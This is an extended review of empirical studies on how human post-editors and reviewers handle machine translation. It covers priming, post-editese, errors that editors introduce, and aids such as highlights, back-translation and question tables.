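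Even this small relationship may have nothing to do with priming. A long sentence full of customs terms gives both the machine and the translator more chances to go wrong, so both could make errors in the same sentences even if the translator never saw the machine's version. Post-editors could also have simply missed some of the machine's errors. If they overlooked three in every hundred mistranslations at random and the revisers caught them, each additional mistranslation in the machine's version would be associated with an average of 0.03 more in the post-edited version.

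Vardaro and colleagues acknowledge that they counted errors by sentence and had not yet checked whether the revisers changed the same words as the post-editors. That check would help identify misses, but it would not rule out sentence difficulty as the cause. Other translators would have to translate the same sentences from scratch to test that.

### How a suggestion affects the final translation

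Green, Heer and Manning (2013), in *The Efficacy of Human Post-Editing for Language Translation*, compared translation with and without a machine version shown first. They tested 48 freelance translators, 16 each for Arabic, French and German. Each translated 27 English sentences from Wikipedia. For some sentences, the text box already contained Google Translate's version, which the translators could edit or delete, and for the others it was empty.

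Green and colleagues counted the character changes needed to turn Google's version into each finished translation. In all three languages, the post-edited translations were closer to Google's version than the unaided ones were. Crowd workers who compared the translations in pairs also judged the post-edited ones better, although the evidence was weaker in German. The translators worked faster with the suggestions, typed less, and paused less often but for longer.

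Green and colleagues conclude that the suggestions primed the translators but still led to new translations, since the finished texts differed from both Google's version and the unaided ones. The measure of closeness can't show how the suggestions influenced the translators. Someone who reads an acceptable sentence has little reason to replace it, even if they would have written it differently. The suggestions may have kept translators from thinking of other wordings, or they may only have saved typing.

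The quality result also calls for some caution, because crowd workers tend to judge machine output more leniently than professional translators do. But these crowd workers could see the English and a reference translation, which would have helped them notice changes of meaning. The experiment is therefore reasonable evidence that the machine's wording can influence a translation without making it worse.

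### Traces of the machine in the finished text

If post-editors keep much of the machine's wording, their translations may differ as a group from those that people write from scratch. Researchers call the supposed differences post-editese. Toral (2019), in *Post-editese*, looked for them in three collections of translations covering five language directions. One of his measures was the type-token ratio:

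type-token ratio = number of different words / total number of words

A text that repeats the same words has a lower ratio. In every translation direction, the post-edited translations had a ratio 1.2% to 4.8% lower than those written from scratch, and the raw machine translations had the lowest. Post-edited texts were also closer than translations from scratch to the source language's typical order of nouns, verbs and other word classes. Toral's explanation is that post-editors add some variety to the machine's text, but priming keeps them from matching the variety of a translation from scratch.

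Two of the three collections are weak evidence for this comparison. In one, the human translators worked from Czech originals, while the machines worked from English, German or Spanish versions. In another, professionals did the post-editing, but volunteers may have done the translations from scratch. Post-editors in both collections were also told to edit only lightly, so they would have deliberately kept much of the machine's wording. The third collection, of Chinese news translated into English, has none of these problems, and it shows the largest drop in variety, 4.8%.

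Other studies found little or no evidence of this effect. Toral describes one from 2017 in which neither translation students nor a computer program using 55 features of the text could pick out the post-edited translations. Farrell, in *Current evidence of post-editese*, cites another that found traces of the machine translation in only one of two literary texts. Measures that cover a whole text may be too broad to detect a preference for particular phrases, so Farrell counted the different ways students in Milan translated two common English expressions into Italian. One was "there are", which occurred four times in a short text about Slovakia.

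| Italian for "there are" | Translated from scratch | DeepL's version | Post-edited |
|---|---|---|---|
| *ci sono* | 50% | 75% | 65% |
| *vi sono* | 7% | 25% | 24% |
| Something else | 43% | 0% | 11% |

Both of DeepL's phrases are correct, so the post-editors who kept them had no error to overlook or ignore. That makes this cleaner evidence of priming than the Commission's files. *Vi sono*, the more formal phrase, is especially strong evidence because few students chose it when they translated from scratch, but post-editors used it about as often as DeepL did. However, Farrell had told them that the job was urgent, and leaving a correct phrase alone is quickest. The result shows that they accepted the machine's wording more often, but not that they couldn't think of another.

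By counting such phrases, Farrell could tell whether a text was post-edited or translated from scratch about 70% to 75% of the time, compared with 50% by guessing. The method had worked on all six texts in a 2018 test. He concludes that post-editing, at least with DeepL, now reduces the variety of vocabulary less than it used to. However, the earlier test used Google Translate, which still translated all four occurrences of "there are" in the same way. Post-editors may also be copying as much as ever, because copying is harder to detect when a system's choice of phrases is closer to that of human translators.

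In *BlAInded by Fluency*, Scourneau and De Faria Pires (2026) had GPT-5 translate a British newspaper editorial into French twice, once with a plain request and once with instructions to vary the vocabulary and use natural French sentence structures. Six master's students post-edited the first, more literal version, and six others the second, more idiomatic one. The students largely kept the machine's vocabulary. The type-token ratios of the two versions, a measure of vocabulary variety, were 0.506 and 0.534 before editing and averaged 0.503 and 0.530 afterwards. The versions also differed in how closely they followed the English sentence structure, but this difference was no longer reliable after editing. With only six students in each group, the study could have missed a moderate difference.

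The students also handled the errors differently.

| | Literal version | Idiomatic version |
|---|---|---|
| Errors in the machine's text | 31 | 24 |
| Share that students left untouched | 49.2% | 70.8% |
| Share that students correctly fixed | 30.6% | 15.2% |

The idiomatic version started with seven fewer errors than the literal one, but students left slightly more of its errors untouched (about 17 on average, compared with 15). If failed repairs are included, roughly 20 of the machine's errors remained in each idiomatic text and 21 or 22 in each literal one, so most of the initial advantage had disappeared. In Yamada's experiment with Japanese students, by contrast, the better system still led to a clearly better final text.

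One passage described a war that had horrified "European populations". The idiomatic version translated this as *opinions publiques* (public opinion), omitting "European", and three of the six students did not restore the word. Scourneau and De Faria Pires suggest that the more natural French made such losses harder to notice, or that students became less vigilant because they had less to rewrite. The two versions did not contain the same errors, so those in the idiomatic version may also have been harder to detect in any wording. Students also varied widely within a group. Among those given the literal version, one left about 29% of the errors untouched and another about 77%.

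### What post-editors stop asking about

Recordings of people thinking aloud give some idea of how a machine's draft changes their decisions. For *Quite puzzling when I first read it*, Kolb had five literary translators translate a very short Ernest Hemingway story into German. About ten years later, she had five others post-edit DeepL's version. In the story, an American soldier falls in love with a woman called Luz at a hospital in Italy, near the end of the First World War. After he leaves for home, "Luz went back to Pordenone to open a hospital."

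Several of the translators found this sentence strange. They wondered whether Luz was a doctor or a nurse, why she would open a hospital if she wanted to go to America, and whether the hospital was a military one. Their German versions had four different verbs for "open", and three of them called the hospital a *Lazarett* (a military hospital). Four of the five post-editors kept DeepL's verb and its ordinary word for a hospital, *Krankenhaus*. Two of them read the sentence in English and in German and moved on. Another briefly considered *Lazarett* but left the machine's word for the time being.

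The post-editors read more of the English aloud than the translators did, and they noticed that DeepL had left out a kiss at the railway station. But they were checking whether the German matched the English, and *Krankenhaus* does match "hospital". The translators had to decide what kind of hospital it was before they could write anything, while the post-editors already had a word with no obvious error. All five translators also rendered "searchlights" with a German word that suggests a war, while three of the post-editors kept DeepL's more general word for a spotlight or headlight.

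Kolb's study is too small to show how common this is. Over the whole story, the post-edited versions were only slightly more alike than the translations, and the difference was not reliable. The post-editors had never post-edited before, and literary translators have more freedom to interpret than people translating a manual. But the recordings show that someone can compare a sentence carefully with the source and still adopt the machine's reading without considering another.

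### Do people do worse than without the machine's text?

The influence of the machine's wording matters less if the finished translation is as good as what the reviewer would have produced alone. Jia, Carl and Wang (2019) tested this in *How does the post-editing of neural machine translation compare with from-scratch translation* with thirty first-year postgraduate translation students in China, who worked from English into Chinese on four texts of about 150 words each. Half the students post-edited Google's neural translation of a text while the other half translated it from scratch, and the groups swapped tasks for the next text.

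Four evaluators rated a sample of the sentences for fluency and accuracy on a four-point scale.

| Average rating | From scratch | Post-edited |
|---|---|---|
| Dishwasher manual, fluency | 3.31 | 3.25 |
| Dishwasher manual, accuracy | 3.29 | 3.20 |
| Drinks brochure, fluency | 3.19 | 3.33 |
| Drinks brochure, accuracy | 3.16 | 3.19 |

None of these differences was reliable, and Jia and colleagues conclude that the two methods gave equal quality. But the ratings covered only six of the thirty students, and the evaluators agreed with each other barely more often than chance, so the ratings could easily have missed a real difference. When the same evaluators had to pick the best version of each sentence from three written from scratch and three post-edited, they chose one written from scratch 60.2% of the time and a post-edited one 33.7% of the time. Jia and colleagues think style may explain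 this preference, since the ratings didn't include it.

Zhang and Qian found a clearer disadvantage to post-editing among ten second-year undergraduates. The students scored an average of 76.7 when they translated a news text of about 300 words from scratch and 70.8 when they post-edited another. They also left more accuracy errors in the post-edited text (17.9 compared with 14.4). Yet eight of the ten said they felt more confident when post-editing. By contrast, 26 of the thirty postgraduates in the other experiment thought their translations from scratch were better.

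The undergraduates' lack of experience is the obvious explanation for the different results. They had taken only a few basic translation courses, while 27 of the 30 postgraduates had passed an advanced English examination. The postgraduates could also check doubtful terms on the internet, whereas the undergraduates had only a printed dictionary. This would have made it harder for the undergraduates to translate from scratch too, but post-editors, unlike translators, have to suspect an error before they know which words to look up.

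Zhang and Qian's result may also be partly due to a difference in difficulty between the texts. All ten students translated the same text from scratch and post-edited the same second text. The researchers matched the two for vocabulary, sentence length and the number of likely problems, but if the second was still a little harder, post-editing would look worse than it is. Jia and colleagues avoided this problem by having the groups swap tasks. Their design was better, but their measure of quality was weaker. The evaluators' preference for sentences written from scratch also suggests that the two experiments' results differ less than their conclusions.

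Inexperience alone does not make post-editing worse than translating from scratch. In Lesznyák's study, Hungarian beginners who post-edited DeepL's version left fewer errors than those who translated the text from scratch. Nitzke's participants left half as many content mistakes when they post-edited with access to the source text as when they translated from scratch.

These results are easier to reconcile if whether a draft helps depends on its quality as well as on the reviewer. A beginner who corrects few of the machine's errors may still do better with a good draft than without one, but worse with a poor draft. Zhang and Qian did not count the errors in the machine's version before the students edited it, so it is unclear how good the draft was.

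People who work from the same draft are also more likely to make the same mistakes. When Zhang and Qian's students translated "native English speaker" from scratch, several got it wrong in different ways. One wrote the equivalent of "people who use English as the main language". Anyone comparing two such translations would see that they disagreed and could check the passage again. But seven of the ten post-editors had the same wrong translation, equivalent to "English speakers with no other language". If someone compared two of the ten post-edited texts at random, there would be a 47% chance that both contained this error, and the person could easily take the agreement as a sign that the translation was right.

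## How often do reviewers damage text that was correct?

The correction rate doesn't count the errors that reviewers introduce. A reviewer who rewrote every phrase would change all of the machine's errors but also add new ones. Language models come close to rewriting everything when they post-edit. *Testing the Deliteralization Hypothesis in Human and Machine Translation* (2026) reports that they overwrote 87% to 99% of human drafts, while human post-editors altered 52% of the segments.

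### Twenty students and a ChatGPT translation

People are more selective, but they can still introduce errors that offset many of their corrections. Mihalache and Varela Salinas (2026), in *Meaning-Making Process and Error Dynamics in ChatGPT-Mediated Translation*, asked twenty undergraduates to translate a 127-word German news item about Spanish inflation with ChatGPT-4.5 and then correct the result. The students were native Spanish speakers on a specialised translation course, but most had only intermediate German. They had 45 minutes and could use dictionaries, terminology databases and articles from the Spanish business press. ChatGPT gave each student a slightly different translation, so the researchers compared each final text with that student's starting version.

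They recorded 67 errors by ChatGPT. The students corrected 37 of these, left 23 unchanged and replaced 7 with a different error. They also turned 28 correct passages into errors, and reworded another 37 correct passages harmlessly. With these figures, the formula for errors left gives:

errors left = 67 × (1 − 37/67) + 28 = 30 + 28 = 58

The students corrected 55% of the errors, but the total fell by only nine, or 13%. Almost half the errors in the final texts were in passages that ChatGPT had translated correctly.

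Even this small improvement was only in the easier categories.

| Kind of error | In ChatGPT's versions | Corrected | Added by students | In the final texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminology | 20 | 10 | 9 | 19 |
| Verb tense | 14 | 3 | 4 | 15 |
| Meaning | 5 | 2 | 3 | 6 |
| All other kinds | 28 | 22 | 12 | 18 |

Errors in terminology, tense and meaning rose from 39 to 40, while other errors, such as those in typography, style and syntax, fell by ten.

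One student replaced the correct Spanish for "consumer prices" with a phrase meaning "retail prices". Another changed a statistics office's "first estimate" to a "rough calculation". In a sentence about experts who "had expected" a larger price rise, ChatGPT translated the German verb into Spanish as "expected". A student reworded two other parts of that sentence but left the verb unchanged. Some of the damage was trivial, such as writing one percentage with a symbol and the next in words, but the total of 58 counts it the same as a wrong term.

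The counts come from a single short text and are pooled across students who differed widely. Mihalache and Varela Salinas marked the errors themselves and report no measure of how closely they agreed.

A bigger problem is that all the recorded cases come from twelve of the twenty students. Mihalache and Varela Salinas first write that every change the other eight made was correct and necessary. But if those students had corrected any of ChatGPT's errors, the corrections should appear in the counts. The researchers later acknowledge that they can't tell whether these students were confident in leaving the text alone, made little effort, or deliberately accepted it because it was fluent.

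The missing cases could change the result considerably. The twelve students with recorded cases started with an average of 5.6 machine errors each. At the same rate, the other eight would have started with about 45 in total. The correction rate for the whole class would be 73% if those eight corrected all 45 errors, and 33% if they handed in ChatGPT's text unchanged.

### How many edits are unnecessary

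Students in Finland also made many needless changes, but did much less damage relative to what they fixed. Koponen and Salmi (2017), in *Post-editing quality*, analysed how five translation students corrected a Finnish translation of a 385-word BBC page on how readers can send in material. The translation combined output from three MT systems. The students could see the English and were told to keep as much of the machine's text as possible, changing only what was wrong or unclear.

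The students made 679 edits, counted word by word, and 91% of them were correct. However, 235 (about 34%) were correct but unnecessary because the machine's wording was already acceptable. Another 36 turned a correct word into an error, often by deleting something the sentence needed. The students also edited 20 wrong words without correcting them and overlooked another 36. Excluding 11 edits that were only partly necessary, they reduced wrong words from 433 to 92.

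The Finnish students added about seven errors each, while the twelve Spanish students with recorded cases added just over two each. The Finnish students still improved their text far more, because each had about 87 wrong words to correct in the machine translation. The comparison is rough, since one study counted words and the other counted passages.

About 13% of the Finnish students' unnecessary edits introduced an error, compared with 43% of the Spanish students' changes to correct text. Many of the Finnish edits were safe, such as dropping a pronoun that is optional in Finnish. The Spanish students often replaced technical terms, where a near-synonym can easily be wrong.

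Professionals make unnecessary changes too. In the European Commission experiment, Vardaro and colleagues found that translators changed 196 of 1,197 correct control words, or 16%. They don't report how many of the replacements were wrong, so we can't tell how often these changes damaged the text. *Translation Revision and Post-editing* describes a 2013 study by de Almeida in which twenty people post-edited computing texts into French or Brazilian Portuguese. On average, they each made 45 changes in 1,008 words that were only a matter of preference. According to Koponen and Salmi, de Almeida's participants also introduced new errors in about 5% of the cases she analysed and failed to make a necessary change in 11% to 15%.

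The Finnish 34% is a share of all edits, while the Commission's 16% is a share of correct words, so the two aren't directly comparable. As a share of all the words in the finished Finnish texts, unnecessary edits also come to 16%.

### Edits as a measure of error

Many studies treat whatever an editor changes as an error in the original text. *What's the Difference Between Professional Human and Machine Translation?* (Fischer and Läubli, 2020) provides a good test of this assumption. Ten in-house translators at an insurance company received German documents with translations into English, French or Italian. Half the segments came from professional translators and half from an MT system trained on the company's texts, but the researchers told participants that everything was machine translation and asked them to correct spelling and grammar but not style.

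In English, participants edited 13% of the human-translated segments and 25% of the machine-translated ones. In French, they edited 28% and 38%. In Italian, they edited more of the human segments (27% against 20%), though this difference could be due to chance. Across all three languages, they edited 24% of the human translations and 28% of the machine translations. One participant said the machine had "overcorrected" a sentence that a person had written.

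If every edited segment contained an error, nearly a quarter of the professional translators' segments would be faulty. Some of them were, since the participants marked wrong terms in 5% to 11% of the human segments, depending on the language. Other edits may have been matters of preference. The mixing of sources also created problems that neither translation had on its own. In one French document, the machine and the human translator used different terms for a sole proprietorship, and a participant objected to the human's term partly because it came second. (It also differed from the company's approved term.)

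We can therefore learn little about a machine translation from an editing rate of 28% unless we know how much the same people would change in a good human translation. Even that comparison doesn't give the number of errors, because human translations contain errors too. Fischer and Läubli had no group that knew which segments were human, so they can't say whether the false label made people edit more.

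A larger experiment on English–Czech translation shows that the amount of editing can even suggest the wrong conclusion. Zouhar, Tamchyna and colleagues (2021), in *Neural Machine Translation Quality and Post-Editing Performance*, had fifteen professionals edit translations from various sources and seventeen others review the results. In the first round, editors changed the human translation much less than the machine ones. On a scale where 1 means identical, the human translation had a similarity of 0.90 to its edited version, while the machine translations averaged 0.75.

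For the second round, the researchers added an unedited human translation and an unedited machine translation, and asked the reviewers to correct only real errors and rate their severity. The reviewers changed the human translation more (its similarity to the corrected version was 0.87, compared with 0.92 for the machine translation), but they gave the machine translation a worse error score (0.83 per sentence, compared with 0.59). This may be because rewording a clumsy sentence changes many characters, while correcting a wrong number may change only one.

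*A product and process analysis of post-editor corrections* (Koponen, Salmi and Nikulin, 2019), a follow-up to the Finnish pilot, directly compared the number of edits with the number that were necessary. In the study, 33 students edited the same BBC page, with the three systems' translations rotated so that everyone worked on some of each.

| | Neural | Statistical | Rule-based |
|---|---|---|---|
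| Total edits | 1,667 | 1,499 | 1,972 |
| Necessary edits, including failed repairs | 1,044 | 1,069 | 708 |
| Unnecessary edits, including new errors | 623 | 430 | 1,264 |
| Errors left in the final texts | 148 | 153 | 185 |

The rule-based system looked the worst of the three by total edits, but its output needed the fewest corrections. Students mostly removed optional pronouns or switched between the singular and plural forms of "you". Despite the extra editing, the final texts had slightly more errors than those from the other systems.

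The result depends partly on the instructions. The students were doing a light edit, so the researchers counted changes as unnecessary if they only made the forms of "you" consistent. A client might well want those changes in a full edit. The assessors agreed about 90% of the time on whether an edit was necessary, and about 95% of the time on whether it was correct. Disagreement was much greater in *skLEP* (2025), which presents a set of Slovak tests for language models. Annotators reviewed 30 machine translations that a native speaker had chosen to edit, and decided that 16 had not needed editing.

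Whether edits improve the text also matters when developers train MT systems on edited text. *Post-edits Are Preferences Too* (2024) describes a way to train systems to prefer the edited version over the machine's, on the assumption that the editor improved it. In the Spanish students' texts, only 37 of the 109 recorded changes replaced an error with something correct.

### Catching more errors and spoiling more text

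Reviewers who become more suspicious will usually change more wrong passages, but also more correct ones. The results for the five students in the Finnish pilot partly fit this pattern. The student who edited the most words (169) also spoiled the most correct ones (17), while the student who edited the fewest (89) accounted for more than half of the overlooked errors. But that student also spoiled seven correct words, more than any of the remaining three, so editing less did not prevent damage.

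How many errors a reviewer can fix without damaging correct text depends on how well they can tell the two apart. The Commission's translators did this much better for some kinds of words than for others.

| Kind of word | Changed when wrong | Changed when right |
|---|---|---|
| Mistranslation or wrong term | 74% | 12% |
| Function word | 43% | 17% |
| Style | 18% | 18% |

Reviewers were about six times as likely to change a mistranslation as the correct word in the same place. But they were about as likely to change an official style correction as the official style error it replaced. If they had made more style edits, they would have caught more of the errors but also changed more of the corrections.

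Whether these needless changes outweigh the corrections depends on how many correct passages there are and how risky each change is:

I = N × f × d

I is again the number of errors the reviewer adds, N is the number of correct passages, f is the share of those passages that the reviewer changes, and d is the share of those changes that introduce an error.

Suppose a text contains 1,000 terms, of which 50 are wrong, and a reviewer corrects wrong terms and changes right ones at the Commission translators' rates for mistranslations. The reviewer corrects 37 of the wrong terms and changes about 116 of the right ones. If 13% of these needless changes introduce an error, as in the Finnish pilot, the reviewer adds 15 errors and the total falls from 50 to 28. If 43% do, as among the Spanish students, the reviewer adds 50 errors and the total rises to 63. A reviewer who corrects 74% of the wrong terms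 can therefore still leave the text with more errors than it had before.

If a better machine translation had only ten wrong terms, even the less risky reviewer would make it worse, correcting seven or eight errors and introducing about 16 new ones. These examples probably exaggerate the danger, because the Commission experiment tested words that had a plausible alternative, and half of the tested words were wrong. In an ordinary text with few errors, reviewers would probably leave more of the correct words alone.

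A reviewer who can't tell an unfamiliar but correct phrase from a wrong one will miss errors and damage correct text. In one Spanish version, ChatGPT translated "consumer prices" as *precios de los consumidores* (literally "the consumers' prices"), which is not the established term. Another version had the correct *precios al consumidor*, but a student changed it to *precios al por menor* (retail prices). Someone who doesn't know the term could easily accept the first version and "correct" the second. Telling this person to trust the machine more would protect the wrong term as well as the correct one, and telling them to trust it less would make them more likely to change both. Checking the term in a Spanish newspaper could settle both cases. The students were allowed to do that, but Mihalache and Varela Salinas did not record whether they did.

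## Can highlights, back-translation or training make up for missing skill?

Looking up a term in a Spanish newspaper only helps a reviewer who can read Spanish and already doubts the term. Researchers have tried other aids for people who can't read the translation or don't know where to look for errors. Many of these use quality estimation, software that predicts where a translation is wrong without a correct translation to compare it with. It can highlight suspicious words for a bilingual reviewer who lacks practice, or judge the translation for someone who doesn't know the target language. Back-translation, which translates the text back into the source language, is also meant for people who can't read the target language. Training is meant to give reviewers the practice they lack.

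### Highlights for people who know both languages

Sarti, Zouhar and colleagues (2025), in *QE4PE*, tested highlights with 42 professional translators working from English into Italian or Dutch. Six of them edited the texts in advance, 24 did the main task and twelve judged the results. The main task had 325 passages from medical abstracts and social media posts, all translated by the same neural system. The 24 translators worked in four groups of six, with three people for each language:

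- One group had no highlights.
- One had highlights from a trained model, which had learned from errors that people had marked in other translations.
- One had highlights based on the translation system's own uncertainty. The researchers ran the system ten times with random parts of its network switched off, and highlighted the words whose probability varied most.
- One had highlights on words that at least two of the three advance editors had changed.

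The researchers also planted 13 critical errors. For example, they deleted "no" from "No significant differences were found", replaced the name of an enzyme and swapped numbers.

| Source of highlights | Planted errors highlighted | Planted errors edited | Major errors left, Italian | Major errors left, Dutch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 44% | 19 | 24 |
| Trained model | 62% | 60% | 28 | 30 |
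| System's uncertainty | 100% | 60% | 42 | 18 |
| Other translators' edits | 65% | 63% | 6 | 32 |

The last two columns give the average number of major errors per translator in 148 passages that the judges checked. The unedited machine translations of those passages had 55 major errors in Italian and 39 in Dutch.

Translators with highlights edited 16 to 19 percentage points more of the planted errors, which Sarti and colleagues consider a narrow but real benefit. But Italian translators with either kind of machine-made highlights left more major errors than those without any, and in Dutch, only the group with uncertainty highlights left fewer. With three translators per group, one careless or unusually thorough person could account for much of this.

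The uncertainty method highlighted all 13 planted errors in both languages, yet translators left 40% of them unedited. Only two of the six people given these highlights dealt with the missing "no", compared with three of the six without highlights. A missing word can't be highlighted, so the colour presumably fell on neighbouring words that looked fine. A translator who noticed the highlight would still have had to compare the sentence with the English to find out what was wrong.

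Highlights could also make people less careful with the rest of the text. The trained model's results allow a rough check, because it highlighted six of the planted errors in both languages and missed three in both. Translators using it edited 78% of the six highlighted errors, compared with 61% for those without highlights. They edited 36% of the three missed errors, compared with 39% for those without highlights, so there is little sign of reduced care. But the results varied widely between individual errors. All six people without highlights dealt with one of the missed errors, an addition to the text, compared with only three of the six using the trained model.

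Translators who saw highlights edited more than those who didn't in Italian, but less in Dutch. Italian translators changed 5% of the text without highlights and 12% to 16% with them. Dutch translators changed 14% without highlights and 9% to 11% with them. Sarti and colleagues suggest that cultural factors may play a part. Individual habits are at least as likely to explain the difference, because one Dutch translator without highlights changed 32% of the social media text and another only 7%.

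No kind of highlight made translators consistently faster. After the main task, everyone edited more texts without highlights, so the researchers could compare each person's speed with and without them. Two thirds of those who had worked with highlights were slower with them on medical texts, taking up to twice as long, and two thirds were up to three times faster with them on social media posts. Translators may have stopped to check highlighted medical terms, while style problems in a social media post take little time to fix.

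Most of the translators reported that the highlights had not influenced their editing or revealed errors they would otherwise have missed. The results for the planted errors suggest that some translators were wrong.

### How accurate highlights need to be

An earlier experiment had suggested that highlights would help once they became accurate enough. Shenoy, Herbig and colleagues (2021), in *Investigating the Helpfulness of Word-Level Quality Estimation for Post-Editing Machine Translation Output*, asked 16 professional translators and one student to edit 32 English–German passages with highlights of varying accuracy. They measured accuracy with the F1 score:

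F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Precision is the share of flagged words that are wrong, and recall is the share of wrong words that the software flags. A real model scored 63.5%. The researchers simulated better models, with scores of 75%, 85% and 95%, by taking the correct labels and changing some of them.

On a nine-point scale, participants gave the four levels average helpfulness ratings of 1.5, 3.25, 7 and 8. With better highlights, they also worked faster and produced translations closer to a reference version. Shenoy and colleagues conclude that highlights start to help at a score of about 80%, although they tested nothing between 75% and 85%.

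The experiment had no condition without highlights, so it shows that good highlights are better than bad ones, but not whether they are better than none. The measure of quality also favours the simulated highlights. These marked words that differed from the reference version, so anyone who followed them would tend to bring the text closer to that version, even where the original wording was acceptable. Shenoy and colleagues acknowledge this and recommend that future work have people judge the translations.

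The later results weaken the case for an accuracy threshold. The highlights based on other translators' edits were meant to show the best that software could achieve, but only one person who worked with them found them helpful. Sarti and colleagues conclude that more accurate software may not be enough to make highlights useful to professionals, who can already check every sentence themselves. They suggest testing highlights with language learners and non-professional translators, who may have more to gain.

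Highlights seem to work better when the task is to mark errors instead of fixing them. Zouhar, Kocmi and Sachan (2024), in *AI-Assisted Human Evaluation of Machine Translation*, gave evaluators error marks that software had filled in beforehand. The time per marked error fell from 71 to 31 seconds, with no loss of evaluation quality. Part of this drop may not reflect less work, since filling in marks beforehand can also increase the number of marks. The researchers found little automation bias, although annotators in the study by Riley and colleagues had accepted some false error marks.

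### Physicians who could not read the translation

Highlighted words are little help to people who don't know the target language. In *Physician Detection of Clinical Harm in Machine Translation*, Mehandru, Agrawal and colleagues (2023) tested two aids that require no knowledge of that language. They showed 28 sentences from real emergency department discharge instructions, with Chinese translations by Google Translate, to 65 physicians who didn't know Chinese. The physicians had to decide whether to give each translation to a patient who read only Chinese, and say how confident they were.

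Everyone first judged all 28 sentences without help. Then 30 physicians judged them again with a quality label, and 35 with a back-translation by Google Translate. Quality-estimation software produced the label, which rated the translation as consistent with the source, keeping most of its meaning, or keeping only some of it. Three bilingual physicians had already decided which translations were adequate and how much clinical risk each carried.

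The labels improved the physicians' decisions overall. Mehandru and colleagues used a score that adds a physician's confidence for each right decision and subtracts it for each wrong one. The average rose from 11.2 to 19.6 with the labels, but only from 7.9 to 8.6 with back-translation. For dangerous errors, back-translation did better than the labels, as these six examples from the paper show.

| Content of the instruction | Clinical risk of the translation | Right decisions with quality label | Right decisions with back-translation |
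|---|---|---|---|
| Resume two epilepsy drugs and take a third for a week | Life-threatening | 80% | 97% |
| Start two antibiotics at the stated doses | High | 53% | 94% |
| The surgeons drained your knee | High | 37% | 91% |
| Drink fluids today | Moderate | 40% | 89% |
| A vasovagal response caused the fainting | Moderate | 23% | 80% |
| Do not drink or drive while taking a painkiller | Moderate | 43% | 71% |

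The average for these sentences is 46% with the labels and 87% with back-translation. The labels explain much of the gap. Of the nine translations that carried at least a moderate risk, the software labelled two as consistent with the source, five as keeping most of its meaning, and only two with the lowest label. A physician who trusted the labels would have approved some of the dangerous translations.

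Back-translation gave the physicians an English version to compare with the original, so they could see what might have gone wrong in a translation they couldn't read and use their medical knowledge to judge how much it mattered. But physicians with back-translations did worse on the adequate translations than those with labels, probably because some good Chinese sentences were turned back into odd English. Back-translation also failed on some bad translations. One translation of a warning to avoid ibuprofen, naproxen and aspirin carried a mild risk, and only 31% of physicians with back-translations decided correctly about it.

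Which aid is better therefore depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. If an interpreter has already explained the instructions, as the physicians were told to assume, withholding a good translation does limited harm, so back-translation looks safer. The overall score doesn't reflect this difference in harm, because it counts a rejected good sentence the same as an approved dangerous one. The physicians had more confidence in the labels (2.6 out of 5, compared with 1.6 for back-translation), although they let more of the dangerous errors through when using labels.

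### Back-translation and confidence

Results for back-translation were less favourable in an experiment with ordinary web users. For *Backtranslation Feedback Improves User Confidence in MT, Not Quality*, Zouhar, Novák and colleagues (2021) asked 52 English speakers to fill in web forms in Czech or Estonian, for instance with a special request to a hotel. Participants typed a message in English and could reword it until they were satisfied with the machine translation. Depending on the form, they saw a back-translation, highlights on the English words that seemed to cause errors, suggested paraphrases, a combination of these, or nothing. Native speakers then rated the translations.

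| Only aid available | Users' confidence (1–5) | Quality of the translation (1–5) |
|---|---|---|
| Back-translation | 4.15 | 4.24 |
| Paraphrases | 3.61 | 4.17 |
| Highlights | 2.84 | 4.13 |

Back-translation made users much more confident, but none of the aids reliably changed overall quality. Users' confidence correlated only weakly with translation quality (0.14).

Users' rewordings help to explain why quality barely improved. One person wrote "I teach my son English", and the Czech version used the word for an Englishman. Changing "English" to "English language" fixed the error. But another person replaced "has expired" with "is out of date" in a question about an identity card, and the Czech then meant that the card was obsolete. When users who had only back-translation reworded a message, the translation matched their new English better (by 0.33 points), but the new English was further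 from the message they were supposed to send (by 0.24). The remaining gain of 0.10 could easily be due to chance.

The web users' greater confidence was often justified, since most of their translations were good. This also helps explain why the results differed from those of the experiment on physicians. Mehandru and colleagues deliberately chose many difficult sentences, so there were many errors for back-translation to reveal. The web users' translations left less room for improvement.

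### Explanations and questions

Ki, Duh and Carpuat (2025), in *Should I Share this Translation?*, compared back-translation with newer aids. They asked English speakers with little or no Spanish whether translations of COVID-19 information were safe to share with a Spanish-speaking neighbour or needed review by a bilingual person. Ten of the twenty translations were safe and ten were not, mostly because of planted errors that changed the meaning. The 72 participants whose answers counted first judged each translation without help, then again with one of four aids:

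- error highlights on the Spanish words
- a short assessment by a language model
- a back-translation
- a table of questions and answers about the content

The questions come from a method that the same researchers describe in *AskQE* (2025). A language model writes questions about the English text, then answers them twice, once from the original and once from the back-translation. If the original says some patients have very mild symptoms and the back-translation says their symptoms are severe, the answers to a question about symptoms will differ. The table shows the differing answers in another colour so users can concentrate on those facts.

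The counts of changed and unchanged decisions give the following results.

| Aid | Bad translations held back, before → after | Good translations approved, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Highlights | 47% → 54% | 73% → 75% |
| Language model's assessment | 53% → 68% | 73% → 69% |
| Back-translation | 51% → 62% | 69% → 81% |
| Question table | 54% → 69% | 78% → 85% |

Without help, participants held back about half of the bad translations, no better than chance. Every aid except highlights reliably improved the share of correct decisions overall. The highlights marked words the participants couldn't read, and one person complained that knowing a word was wrong was pointless without knowing what it meant.

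The language model's assessments helped people catch bad translations about as well as the question table did, but made them reject slightly more good ones. They also led participants to change a right decision to a wrong one in 13% of cases, compared with 7% to 8% for back-translation and questions. Ki and colleagues prefer aids that let people compare the content themselves over aids that give them a verdict. The results support this for overall accuracy, though each aid had only 18 users. Nobody judged the sentences a second time without an aid, so some of the improvement may have come from having another look.

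Even with the question table, participants approved 31% of the bad translations. Some of these translations contained errors that could have hurt people who relied on them. A table that covers only two or three facts per sentence can also miss errors in the rest of the sentence.

### Errors that back-translation hides

Back-translation fails predictably when the source contains an ambiguous word. In the Commission's customs heading, the system mistakenly used *Zinsen* (bank interest), which would most likely come back into English as "interest", so the English reader would see a perfect match. The same would probably happen with *hóspede* (a hotel guest) on the eBay page, because its usual English translation is also "guest".

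Back-translation makes omissions easier to detect. Another eBay page lost a sentence about auctions when it was translated into Portuguese. That sentence would also be missing from a translation back into English, where someone who knew the original could notice, while someone reading only the Portuguese could not. Back-translation and reading the target text therefore reveal partly different errors.

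Back-translation can also introduce new errors. If "mild" comes back as "severe", an English reader can't tell whether the Spanish is wrong or only the back-translation. Question tables share both problems because they take their answers from the back-translation. Better questions would not reveal that *Zinsen* is wrong if both English texts contained the word "interest".

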